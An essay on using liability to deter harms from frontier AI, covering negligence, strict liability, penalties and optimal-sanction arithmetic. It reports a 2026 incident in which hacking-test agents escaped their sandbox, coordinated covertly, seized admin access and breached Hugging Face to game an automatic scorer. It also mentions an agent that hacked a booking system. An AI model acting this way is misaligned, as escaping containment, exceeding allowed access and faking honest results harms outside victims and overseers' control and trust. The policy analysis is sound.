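# Deterrence as a reason for making AI companies liable for frontier AI harms

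## How the law can sanction an AI company

Liability for frontier AI harms is a company's legal responsibility for damage caused by the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The law can sanction a liable company by making it compensate the people it hurt, pay penalties to the state, change how it works, or stand trial on criminal charges.

Lawyers and philosophers give two main reasons for imposing sanctions. The first is deterrence. If harmful conduct costs a company more than it gains, the company has a reason to avoid it, which makes future harm less likely. The second is culpability, or blame. On this view, a company deserves a sanction only if it intended a harm, knew of the risk, ignored it or carelessly missed it, and the sanction should not exceed the blame. The two reasons often lead to the same result, but not when a careful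 company causes harm. Although nobody is much to blame in that case, making the company pay for the damage may still push it and its competitors to look for a safer way of working.

### From training to harm

Several parties may be involved when an AI model injures someone. The developer trains the model and decides how to test and release it. The operator, which some laws call the deployer, runs the model in a product or in its own work. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Users give the system tasks. The victim may be a user, or may never have dealt with any of the others. Other companies can also be involved. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, courts can divide responsibility among the model's maker, the cloud provider that hosts it, the business that customised it and the person who set the task.

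Harm can start at different points along this chain. In a malfunction, the system does something nobody asked it to do. Axios reported a small example from Australia, where a user told an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using websites and accounts) to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer.

Misuse is harm that a user wants. The National Law Review describes a lawsuit by a woman whose photographs an AI chatbot turned into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued only the company that made the tool, and her complaint does not identify the users. Her choice is understandable, since anonymous users are hard to find and may have little money. Governments bring such cases too. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026),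 British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

A model can also cause harm before its release, because developers test it for dangerous abilities and those tests can go wrong. The best-documented case dates from July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

That month OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that drove most of what followed. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent tasks in which it must exploit a given weakness in software, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed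 to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents improvised a message board inside an internal software service and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

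OpenAI (2026) at first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The investigators disagreed. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because they still needed a way to make their answers look honestly earned. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to fool.

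The damage was limited. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 states that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other service. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers rely on. A later Hugging Face timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the test.

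Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, which noticed only after the attack had ended, came forward on 21 July. Hugging Face did not sue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies investigated and worked on repairs together, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* (2026), Delangue asked for the complete record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for people building defences, instead of damages. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by the end of July.

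Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers Hugging Face's decision not to sue rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry, and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether it recovered its losses privately. Others have since gone to court or opened investigations. But Hugging Face had the most obvious claim for damages, and a system that relies on victims to sue has to account for those who choose not to.

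### What a claimant has to prove

If Hugging Face had sued, it would probably have used tort law, the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation for injuries that others wrongfully cause them. Its most general rule, negligence, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Anyone who fails to do so must pay for the resulting harm. Courts decide what care was reasonable by looking at expert opinion, earlier cases and industry customs. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring a common industry practice counts heavily against a company.

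van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, illustrated the rule two years before the incident with an imaginary case that resembles it. Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, the worm escapes the test environment, and the developer may be liable for poor containment. The July facts show how much there would be to argue about. OpenAI's own report records that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and that staff traced it to agents who were using the internal software service as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, OpenAI shut it down. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A claimant would call this a clear warning. OpenAI could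 reply that it had closed the hole it knew about, and that the agents then found a separate one that nobody had known of. A court applying negligence would have to choose between these accounts.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected even when everyone has done the job properly.

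Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Some states might come to treat AI models as products, which would bring in the rules for defective goods, some of which impose strict liability. Those rules would not help in a case like Hugging Face's, because they apply to goods that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI had not released its prototype.

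The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is unclear. In a civil case, the claimant normally carries it and must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The burden matters a great deal for AI harms because the developer holds the evidence about testing and safeguards. Courts can sometimes ease it by inferring fault from the event itself. The law professor Anat Lior, whom Axios interviewed, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without studying the software.

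The claimant must also prove causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the link between the two is close enough to count in law. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen with an AI tool may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If a third person misuses a system, a court may hold that the misuse broke the link, unless the developer could have foreseen it. The July case is unusually simple here because OpenAI has said that its models did it. OpenAI also could not escape a civil claim in California by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because a state statute cited by Ramakrishnan bars that defence.

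The kind of loss is a further obstacle. Negligence law protects people and property but covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan warns that this could leave some victims of AI systems with no claim. Much of what the attack cost Hugging Face was probably staff time and specialists' fees, which a court might well class as purely financial loss.

### The sanctions and who can seek them

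A claimant who meets these requirements receives compensatory damages, a payment equal to the loss. In some cases a court adds punitive damages to punish the defendant or to deter it and others. American courts generally reserve these for conduct worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of a danger. Both kinds go to the victim, and both normally depend on the victim's willingness to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, so the law affects companies mostly through the sums they agree to pay to avoid a trial.

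Civil penalties are paid to the state. A government lawyer, often a state attorney general in the United States, asks a court to impose them because the company broke a rule, and doesn't need a criminal conviction. Statutes usually set them per violation. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, a thousand violations would cost at most $10 million and a million would cost at most $10 billion, so how a court counts violations can matter more than the rate. The complaint pleads both negligence and strict liability. It also combines sanctions, as claimants often do, by asking for damages, a court order restraining the company and the surrender of its gains.

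The main difference between a regulator's fine and a civil penalty is that the agency itself decides whether there was a breach and sets the amount. The company can then challenge the decision in court. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators can fine companies that do not tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if nobody has been harmed. This is an important advantage for deterrence over damages, which a court can award only after someone has been hurt.

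Criminal sanctions need a prosecutor and, for most serious offences, proof of a guilty mind. The need to prove a guilty mind makes the July incident hard to prosecute. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main US computer-crime statute requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Courts attribute the acts and intentions of certain people to a company, and an AI agent is not one of those people. Slabe explains that American law counts employees acting within their jobs for the company's benefit, while English law counts senior managers.

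If a prosecution succeeds, the fine may be the smaller part of the sanction. A conviction publicly condemns the company, and the court can also put it on probation and require it to build and maintain a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe argues that damages, by contrast, only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Victims and governments can ask for one, and other groups sometimes try. For example, a nonprofit has asked a court to order OpenAI to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An injunction need not cost a company money if the company obeys it, but it can be expensive if it halts a training run or delays a release. A judge can grant a temporary injunction before trial, so it can take effect long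 before any award of damages.

Which of these sanctions, if any, OpenAI should face for July 2026 depends on what justifies a sanction. If the justification is blame, much depends on Delangue's judgement that there was no malice and on whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test in June. If it is deterrence, what matters is how a sanction would change the next test, at OpenAI and at every other developer. In either case, the company has a right to due process, which means notice of the case against it, a chance to see and answer the evidence, a hearing, an impartial decision and a review of that decision. This raises the practical question of how a sanction can be quick and reliable when all of these steps must come first.

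## Calculating the sanction that deterrence requires

Economists have a formula for how large a sanction must be to deter. The idea behind it, that a less certain punishment has to be heavier, is more than two centuries old. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian writer on criminal justice, gave an early version in the 1760s, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham later made it more explicit. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the modern formula to both men. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their survey *law, public enforcement of*, report that after Bentham economists left the subject almost untouched until Gary Becker published an article on it in 1968.

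*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 article) treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, though their basic motives may be the same. Becker then asks how many offences a society should permit. Police, courts and prisons cost money, and at some point preventing one more offence costs more than the offence does. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, calls the result an "optimal amount of crime". The idea is easier to accept for accidents, since few people would ban cars to prevent every crash.

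### Making a company bear the harm it causes

Becker grouped crimes with other activities that impose costs on outsiders, which economists call externalities. In July 2026 OpenAI stood to benefit from what its test revealed about its models, while Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire specialists. A company that considers only its own gains and costs will run more of these risks than it would if it also bore outsiders' losses.

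Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this the core policy problem of frontier AI. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A tax suits climate change because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, while hardly anyone can trace a particular loss to a particular emission. Weil thinks liability suits AI better than a tax, because nobody can easily measure how much risk a training run adds, but investigators will often be able to trace a harm to one system and the company behind it.

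The ideal sanction makes an AI company bear exactly the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. If the company pays less than the harm it causes, it will take some risks whose harm to others exceeds its own gain, and if it pays more, it may give up activities that do more good than harm.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 4% chance of causing a $2 billion harm. For $50 million, it can add a safeguard that cuts the chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm from $80 million (4% of $2 billion) to $20 million. Spending $50 million to prevent $60 million of expected harm would leave society $10 million better off, so the developer should buy the safeguard.

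The company will compare the $50 million with the liability it expects to avoid. That liability depends on how likely the company is to have to pay after a harm, and how much.

| If the harm occurs, the company faces | Expected liability without the safeguard | Expected liability with the safeguard | Saving | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain bill of $2 billion | $80 million | $20 million | $60 million | Yes |
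| One chance in four of paying $2 billion | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | No |
| One chance in four of paying $8 billion | $80 million | $20 million | $60 million | Yes |

In the middle row, the company's expected liability is $20 million without the safeguard (4% × 25% × $2 billion) and $5 million with it (1% × 25% × $2 billion). Even a company that is not malicious or unusually greedy would not spend $50 million to save $15 million, so it would skip a safeguard that society would want it to buy. Damages equal to the harm would persuade it only if it expected to pay them at least five times in six, because the safeguard reduces expected harm by $60 million, and five-sixths of that is $50 million.

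Raising the award to $8 billion makes the expected sanction equal the $2 billion harm. In general, if a harm of size h leads to a sanction with probability p, the sanction should be h/p, so that the expected sanction, p × (h/p), equals h. Here, $2 billion divided by one-quarter is $8 billion. Craswell calls this the multiplier principle, because the court multiplies the harm by 1/p. Delay also weakens deterrence, because a company cares less about a bill that arrives years later.

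### What goes into the probability

Craswell separates the chances of detection, litigation and conviction, and the one-in-four chance is the product of all three. If investigators trace 70% of harms to the responsible company, victims sue in 60% of those cases and win 60% of the suits, the company pays for about 25% of the harms it causes, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. A victim that chooses not to sue, as Hugging Face did, lowers the probability as much as one that never finds out who was responsible.

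Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of its chance of having to pay, not the true chance. If the developer in the example believes that chance is only one in ten, then even with an $8 billion award, the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by just $24 million. The developer would therefore skip the safeguard, even if the court had set the award correctly.

Polinsky and Shavell add the public cost of imposing a fine, such as the cost of investigations and trials, to the formula because the offender causes that cost too. If each successful case cost the state $100 million, the ideal sanction in the example would rise from $8 billion to $8.1 billion.

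Becker's approach implies that the state could save on investigators by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, since a one-in-four chance of paying $8 billion has the same expected value as a one-in-twenty chance of paying $40 billion. In the simplest version of the theory, the state should keep doing this until the fine reaches the most an offender can pay. Polinsky and Shavell add that, even then, the state should accept a little under-deterrence. The last offenders it would deter gain almost as much from the offence as their victims lose, so deterring them achieves little, and enforcement still costs money.

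Rare but very high fines are a poor way to deter AI companies, partly because the companies' assets are limited. People who dislike risk also suffer more from a small chance of a huge fine than from a larger chance of a moderate one, even when the expected fine is the same. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine for them may be well below the maximum. Very high fines for every violation also remove the incentive to choose the lesser harm. If a company faced the largest possible fine as soon as its agents entered one outside server, the fine would give it no reason to stop them before they reached the next forty. Sanctions that rise with the damage keep that incentive, which economists call marginal deterrence.

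### Why one multiplier does not fit every company

The multiplier restores the right incentive in the example because the chance of paying stays at one in four whether or not the company buys the safeguard. In practice, a careful company is probably less likely to lose in court. Suppose the safeguard also reduces the chance of paying after a harm from one in four to one in five. With an $8 billion award, the expected liability is still $80 million without the safeguard, but only $16 million with it. The company would therefore spend up to $64 million on a safeguard that prevents $60 million of harm. An award of $7.5 billion would bring that limit back to $60 million.

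The difference is small here, but it grows as courts get better at telling careful companies from careless ones. This is why Craswell argues that the multiplier is "almost never necessary" for ideal deterrence. The multiplier works if courts calculate it separately for each defendant, but few if any legal systems do that. If the law applies one multiplier to everyone, as American antitrust law does by tripling damages, the best multiplier is usually lower than 1/p, and the best award could sometimes be smaller than the harm.

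So $8 billion is better read as a benchmark than as the correct award. But an award of that size would correct a real weakness in deterrence. A developer that expects to pay for only one harm in four, and to pay only the victim's loss, has too little reason to be careful unless care sharply lowers its chance of paying.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation does not depend on intent or blame, so the award is $8 billion whether the company concealed the danger or honestly overlooked it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that, for deterrence purposes, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. This conflicts with American law, which generally requires malice or something close to it. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for that requirement. If a defendant has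 avoided paying for earlier harms, even by luck, an extra award has to make up for them. Calandrillo also objects to enormous awards based only on how offensive the conduct was.

The two approaches can give opposite results. Deterrence requires no multiplier for a company that recklessly causes harm in front of witnesses and is certain to pay, but it requires a large one for a well-meaning company whose model causes small losses that nobody can trace.

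Who receives the money also makes little difference to the company. In the example, a victim who lost $2 billion would collect $8 billion. If that seems like a windfall, the state could take the extra $6 billion without changing the company's incentive. Craswell points out that most differences between fines and damages do not change their deterrent effect. The recipient matters mainly because victims who expect to receive more are more likely to sue, which raises the probability that the company has to pay.

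Another choice is whether to base the sanction on the harm or on the company's gain. Canceling the gain would make harmful conduct unprofitable, but Polinsky and Shavell prefer harm as the basis because courts make mistakes. Underestimating the gain can eliminate deterrence even when the harm is far larger. In the example, the company gains $50 million by skipping the safeguard, and buying it lowers the company's chance of paying an award by 0.75 percentage points. The smallest award that would cancel the gain is therefore about $6.7 billion. If a court underestimates by 10%, a gain-based award falls to $6 billion. Buying the safeguard would then save only $45 million in expected liability, so the company skips it. A harm-based award falls to $7.2 billion, so buying the safeguard would still save $54 million, and the company buys it.

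Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, argues that harm-based punishment and "enough punishment to deter" are special cases of a broader rule that punishment should equal the net cost of allowing one more crime. That cost includes catching and punishing offenders, so the right punishment may be higher or lower than the harm. Harm is still a reasonable starting point for companies that can pay in cash, because transferring money costs society little compared with running prisons.

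### What the formula needs

The calculation assumes a company that compares costs and probabilities and acts on the result. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) lists the ideal conditions as courts that make no errors and people who are rational, informed and solvent, and calls them unrealistic but useful. An AI developer may be closer to these conditions than a burglar is, since it employs lawyers and accountants to assess legal and financial risks. But it may also be racing a competitor, and it has no established figure for the probability that its next model will cause a disaster.

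Deterrence weakens when courts clear guilty companies, because breaking the rule becomes cheaper, and when they punish innocent ones, because a company that follows the rule may have to pay anyway. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that spending money on accurate decisions can be worthwhile for deterrence, apart from fairness.

The formula also requires a dollar figure for the harm. A court can estimate the cost of replacing servers, but it can't price a death in the same way because, as Cooter observes, a grieving parent may find the idea of an equal exchange between a child and money senseless. Cooter instead works backwards from the precautions that people already expect. If ordinary standards require someone to spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by one in 10,000, the damages should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. This is the sum that makes a calculating company take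 the expected precaution, provided that it always has to pay, and not a measure of the child's value.

This method depends on a shared standard, which exists for seat belts. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, there is much less agreement on how much the developer should spend to cut the risk by a given amount, and the size of the harm is also uncertain. Weil accepts that estimating catastrophic risk is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but replies that regulators and funders have to make the same estimate, if only implicitly, when they decide how much safety to demand. That is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because the risk is hard to estimate, but it does not make the estimate any better.

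### When a sanction deters too much

A sanction above the expected harm can make a company too careful. If the award in the example were $16 billion with the same one-in-four chance, the safeguard would save the company $120 million in expected liability, so it would be willing to pay $100 million for protection worth $60 million. It might also cancel the release, because even with the safeguard it would expect to pay $40 million for a remaining expected harm of $20 million, which is more than the model's expected profit of $30 million before liability.

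Ramakrishnan points out that even a sanction that exactly matches the harm can deter too much, because many of AI's benefits, like many of its harms, go to people other than the developer. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back something that society would be better off having. Ramakrishnan is mainly concerned about strict liability, which may distort developers' choices about which powerful functions to offer and to whom. One example is a tool that can be used both to carry out attacks and to defend against them.

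Suppose the safeguard in the example works by refusing many cybersecurity requests, and honest defenders lose $15 million worth of help. Its value to society falls from $60 million to $45 million, which is less than it costs. But a company that bears the full expected harm still saves $60 million in expected liability, so it buys the safeguard. A court applying negligence could at least consider the defenders' loss when deciding whether leaving the safeguard out was reasonable.

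Weil replies that governments can reward outside benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, without letting companies pass their risks on to others. Excusing developers from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps companies equally whether or not their products benefit anyone else. Weil thinks such an exemption makes sense only if liability would reduce the outside benefits by more than it reduces the risk, and if no better-targeted reward is available.

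Much of this disagreement depends on the kind of safeguard. Isolating a test environment properly takes little away from the public, so the benefits of AI don't excuse a company for neglecting it. When a safeguard blocks a useful function, the public does lose something, and Weil's answer then relies on a legislature paying the right subsidy, which a judge deciding a damages claim can't order. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger in such cases, though it supports weighing the benefits case by case more than it supports low sanctions in general.

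### Prices and prohibitions

Under the formula, damages work like a price, and a company may cause harm as long as it pays. If the safeguard cost $70 million instead of $50 million, the developer would release the model without it and pay the $8 billion award if something went wrong, which would be the right decision under the formula.

Robert Cooter developed this point in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984). According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, Cooter defines a price as money owed for doing something permitted and a sanction, more narrowly than usual, as a penalty for doing something forbidden. He argued that economists had overlooked the difference, and that some misconduct should not be for sale to anyone willing to pay. A price normally depends on the harm and not on the state of mind of the person who caused it, whereas a penalty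 often depends on whether that person acted deliberately. Cooter classes strict liability as a price and negligence as a prohibition.

Companies respond differently to prices and prohibitions. A price rises gradually with the harm, so a small change in it can alter many decisions. A prohibition imposes a penalty that jumps suddenly at the line between legal and illegal conduct. Most companies will stay on the legal side, so moving the line affects them more than moderately raising the penalty does.

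Suppose that a law forbids the developer to release its model without the safeguard, and that inspectors catch one violation in four. Breaking the law saves the company $50 million, so a penalty above $200 million would make violations cost more on average than they save. This is far less than $8 billion, because the company can be penalized for leaving out the safeguard even if no harm follows. Polinsky and Shavell make the same comparison with a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the company for the tank or penalize it only after a spill. Deterrence requires a smaller sum if the fine is for the tank, which helps if the company could not pay for a spill. However, the state must then know which tanks are substandard and must inspect them.

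If companies could be sure of meeting the standard of reasonable care, a penalty well above $200 million would do no harm. Craswell notes that, in theory, it could then rise indefinitely without making anyone too careful. But companies often can't be sure. For example, it is debatable whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it resumed testing in July 2026. When the standard is this unclear, even careful companies face some chance of paying, and a very high penalty can make them too cautious, just as too high a price would.

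Cooter advises using a price when officials can measure the harm but don't know the best way to behave, and a prohibition when they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm. Frontier AI includes both situations. A court can add up the invoices and staff hours from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, while good practice for testing hacking agents is still unsettled, so a price suits such intrusions fairly well. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In that case it's easier to identify and forbid some specific conduct, such as releasing the model without checking whether it can give that help.

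## Checking that companies respond to sanctions

The calculations so far assume that companies change their behavior when the expected sanction changes. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly on people who commit ordinary crimes, less often on companies, and hardly at all on AI developers.

### Likely punishments and heavy ones

The formula treats a likely fine and a rarer, heavier one as equal deterrents if their expected value is the same, but ordinary offenders don't seem to respond to them equally. *Deterrence*, a chapter by the criminologist Nagin that restates the conclusions of his 2013 review, finds that a higher chance of being caught deters crime, while a heavier punishment adds little.

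The evidence on whether harsher penalties deter crime comes from laws that suddenly raise the penalty for some people and not for others. Under California's "three strikes" law, someone with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared people in that position with people who had also been tried for a second serious offense but were convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the long sentence. That is a small effect for such a large threat, and the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at age 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to the harsher adult ones.

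Most of the evidence on how the risk of getting caught affects crime comes from policing. In 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force, and street crimes such as robbery rose sharply. In a later randomized experiment, doubling police patrols at high-crime addresses cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. These results may not apply as well to companies, because fraud in Denmark rose much less than robbery. Visible patrols deter people from robbing shops but do little to prevent misconduct in offices.

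Nagin's conclusion is also narrower than the slogan that certainty deters more than severity, because almost all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest, not the later chances of prosecution and conviction. In the formula, raising any of these chances by the same proportion has the same effect. The criminal evidence can't confirm that, so legislators can't use it to judge whether making AI suits easier to win would deter as much as making harms easier to trace.

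The weak effect of long prison sentences does not show that large fines fail. A twentieth year in prison is far in the future for someone deciding whether to commit a robbery today. But a company pays the twentieth million dollars of a fine on the same day as the first, and it costs just as much. Severity may therefore matter more to a solvent company than to a robber, but this argument is theoretical, and only studies of companies can test it.

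### A probation experiment that did not travel

In 2004 a judge in Hawaii, Steven Alm, began HOPE, a program for people on probation, most of them drug users. Under ordinary probation, officers often missed violations, and when courts did respond, the punishment was late and harsh. Under HOPE, participants called a hotline every weekday morning to learn whether they had to take a drug test that day. Anyone who failed went to jail almost at once, usually for a few days, and most hearings took place within 72 hours.

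*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated the program, partly through a randomized trial. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* reports that after one year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for a new offense, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation, and 13% of the HOPE group's drug tests were positive, compared with 46%. Judges also sentenced HOPE participants to about half as many days behind bars. Making the first jail stay longer did not improve compliance.

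Few studies of punishment have found such large effects, and other places soon copied the program. The US Justice Department funded a trial in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, that randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) found no significant reduction in arrests, apart from drug-related arrests at one site. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), concluded that HOPE worked only as well as ordinary probation and had a higher median cost over six months.

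Some of the difference may come from how well each place ran the program. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that a less skillful version might not do as well, and that Hawaii's probation officers had unusually good training. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates programs, reports that all four sites followed the original model with moderate to high fidelity, but that some failed to ensure quick hearings. If the method works only with exceptional staff, it is a weak basis for a general rule.

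The trial did find that HOPE participants were less likely to fail a drug test, although only 149 people took the test used for that comparison. If the result is right, the program changed the behavior officers checked every week but not the wider behavior the checks were supposed to influence. An AI regulator could have the same problem. A developer that faces a quick and certain penalty for missing a safety report will probably file the report, whether or not its models become safer.

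### Whether speed matters

HOPE made punishment both faster and more certain, so it couldn't show which of the two mattered. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats Into a Model*, separated them in a survey of 252 university students about drinking and driving. Students' answers varied with the severity of the punishment and more strongly with its likelihood, but not detectably with how soon it would follow. The survey asked about a hypothetical choice, so it is weak evidence of what people do in a real one.

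In theory, too, the speed of punishment has an unclear effect on people. Someone facing a short jail term may want to get it over with, in which case delay makes the punishment worse. Jaynes and Wilson (2022), in *Dreading delayed punishment*, argue that people generally prefer immediate sanctions for this reason. People also differ in how they treat the future. Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, used survey data on 6,504 adolescents to separate those who valued the future less from those who failed to think about it at all. Only failing to think about the future predicted violence, while valuing it less was the better predictor of property crime.

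None of this research was on companies. The theory is simpler for them, because Nagin makes an exception for fines, which are always worth postponing. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value an $8 billion award due in five years at about $5 billion today. In the example from the previous section, the safeguard would then reduce the company's expected liability by only about $37 million, so the company would no longer spend $50 million on it. Interest on the award could restore the incentive if the court charged it from the date of the harm. The case for speed is therefore stronger for companies than the student survey suggests, but it rests on arithmetic, and nobody has shown it in an experiment.

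### Fines for companies

Studies of companies are fewer and weaker. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues collected 106 studies of laws, fines, inspections and other attempts to prevent corporate offending. They judged the evidence to be of low quality and found that older studies were more likely to report an effect, perhaps because their designs were weaker. New or stricter laws had a small deterrent effect on companies.

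Several of the same researchers then pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They found that, among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. The policies that looked most promising combined regular inspections with cooperation or education. Laws alone and punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect at company level. Combinations of several measures worked most consistently, for companies and for the individuals in them.

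This is discouraging for a regime that relies on damages. A company that feared only the size of the penalty should respond to punishment alone, and the pooled studies don't show that it does. But the average covers very different offenses and penalties, and the studies may have missed an effect that was too small or too variable to detect. A close study of one industry gives a clearer picture.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting two common water pollutants and reported its discharges every month. The mills broke their limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

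In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds among all the mills in the same state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others. Shimshack and Ward's explanation is that managers learn how strict a regulator is by seeing it act, and they learn almost as much from a competitor's fine as from their own. In the second year, the drop was only about 27%. Formal warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

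Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. A 1% increase in the amount reduced violations by about 0.11%, so if that rate held for larger changes, doubling every fine would cut violations by only about 7%. This resembles the pattern among ordinary offenders, and it fits the point that a company acts on its own estimate of the chance of paying. The fines alone were too small to make up for so many unpunished violations. They probably worked by leading managers to expect worse consequences next time, such as larger fines and a worse relationship with the regulator.

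The study may also explain part of the disappointing average in the pooled studies. Earlier pollution research examined only the sanctioned plant. If most of the benefit appears at other plants, that research missed most of it.

The main weakness is that the mills measured their own pollution, so after a fine a manager could report less pollution without producing less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported violations became more common when an inspector was present, as they should if mills cheated at other times, and found no significant difference. But inspectors had to give managers advance notice of visits, so a mill could have cut its pollution only while they were there. The 24 fines also came from only eight of the 23 regulators in the sample, which makes it risky to apply the two-thirds figure to another industry.

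### Publicity and reputation

The public also learns about a company's conduct when the company is sanctioned. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) measures the effect of this publicity separately from that of the penalty. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, started issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce the cutoff. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff were therefore much alike, except that newspapers were likely to write about those above it.

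When a penalty fell just above the cutoff for a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations at later inspections. They also had fewer of the inspections that follow a death or serious injury, so the improvement was not limited to recorded violations. The 2017 draft conservatively estimated that one press release had the same effect as 40 extra inspections, and the published version, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), put the figure at 210. The gap shows that these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, so the drop in violations at neighboring workplaces is the firmer result.

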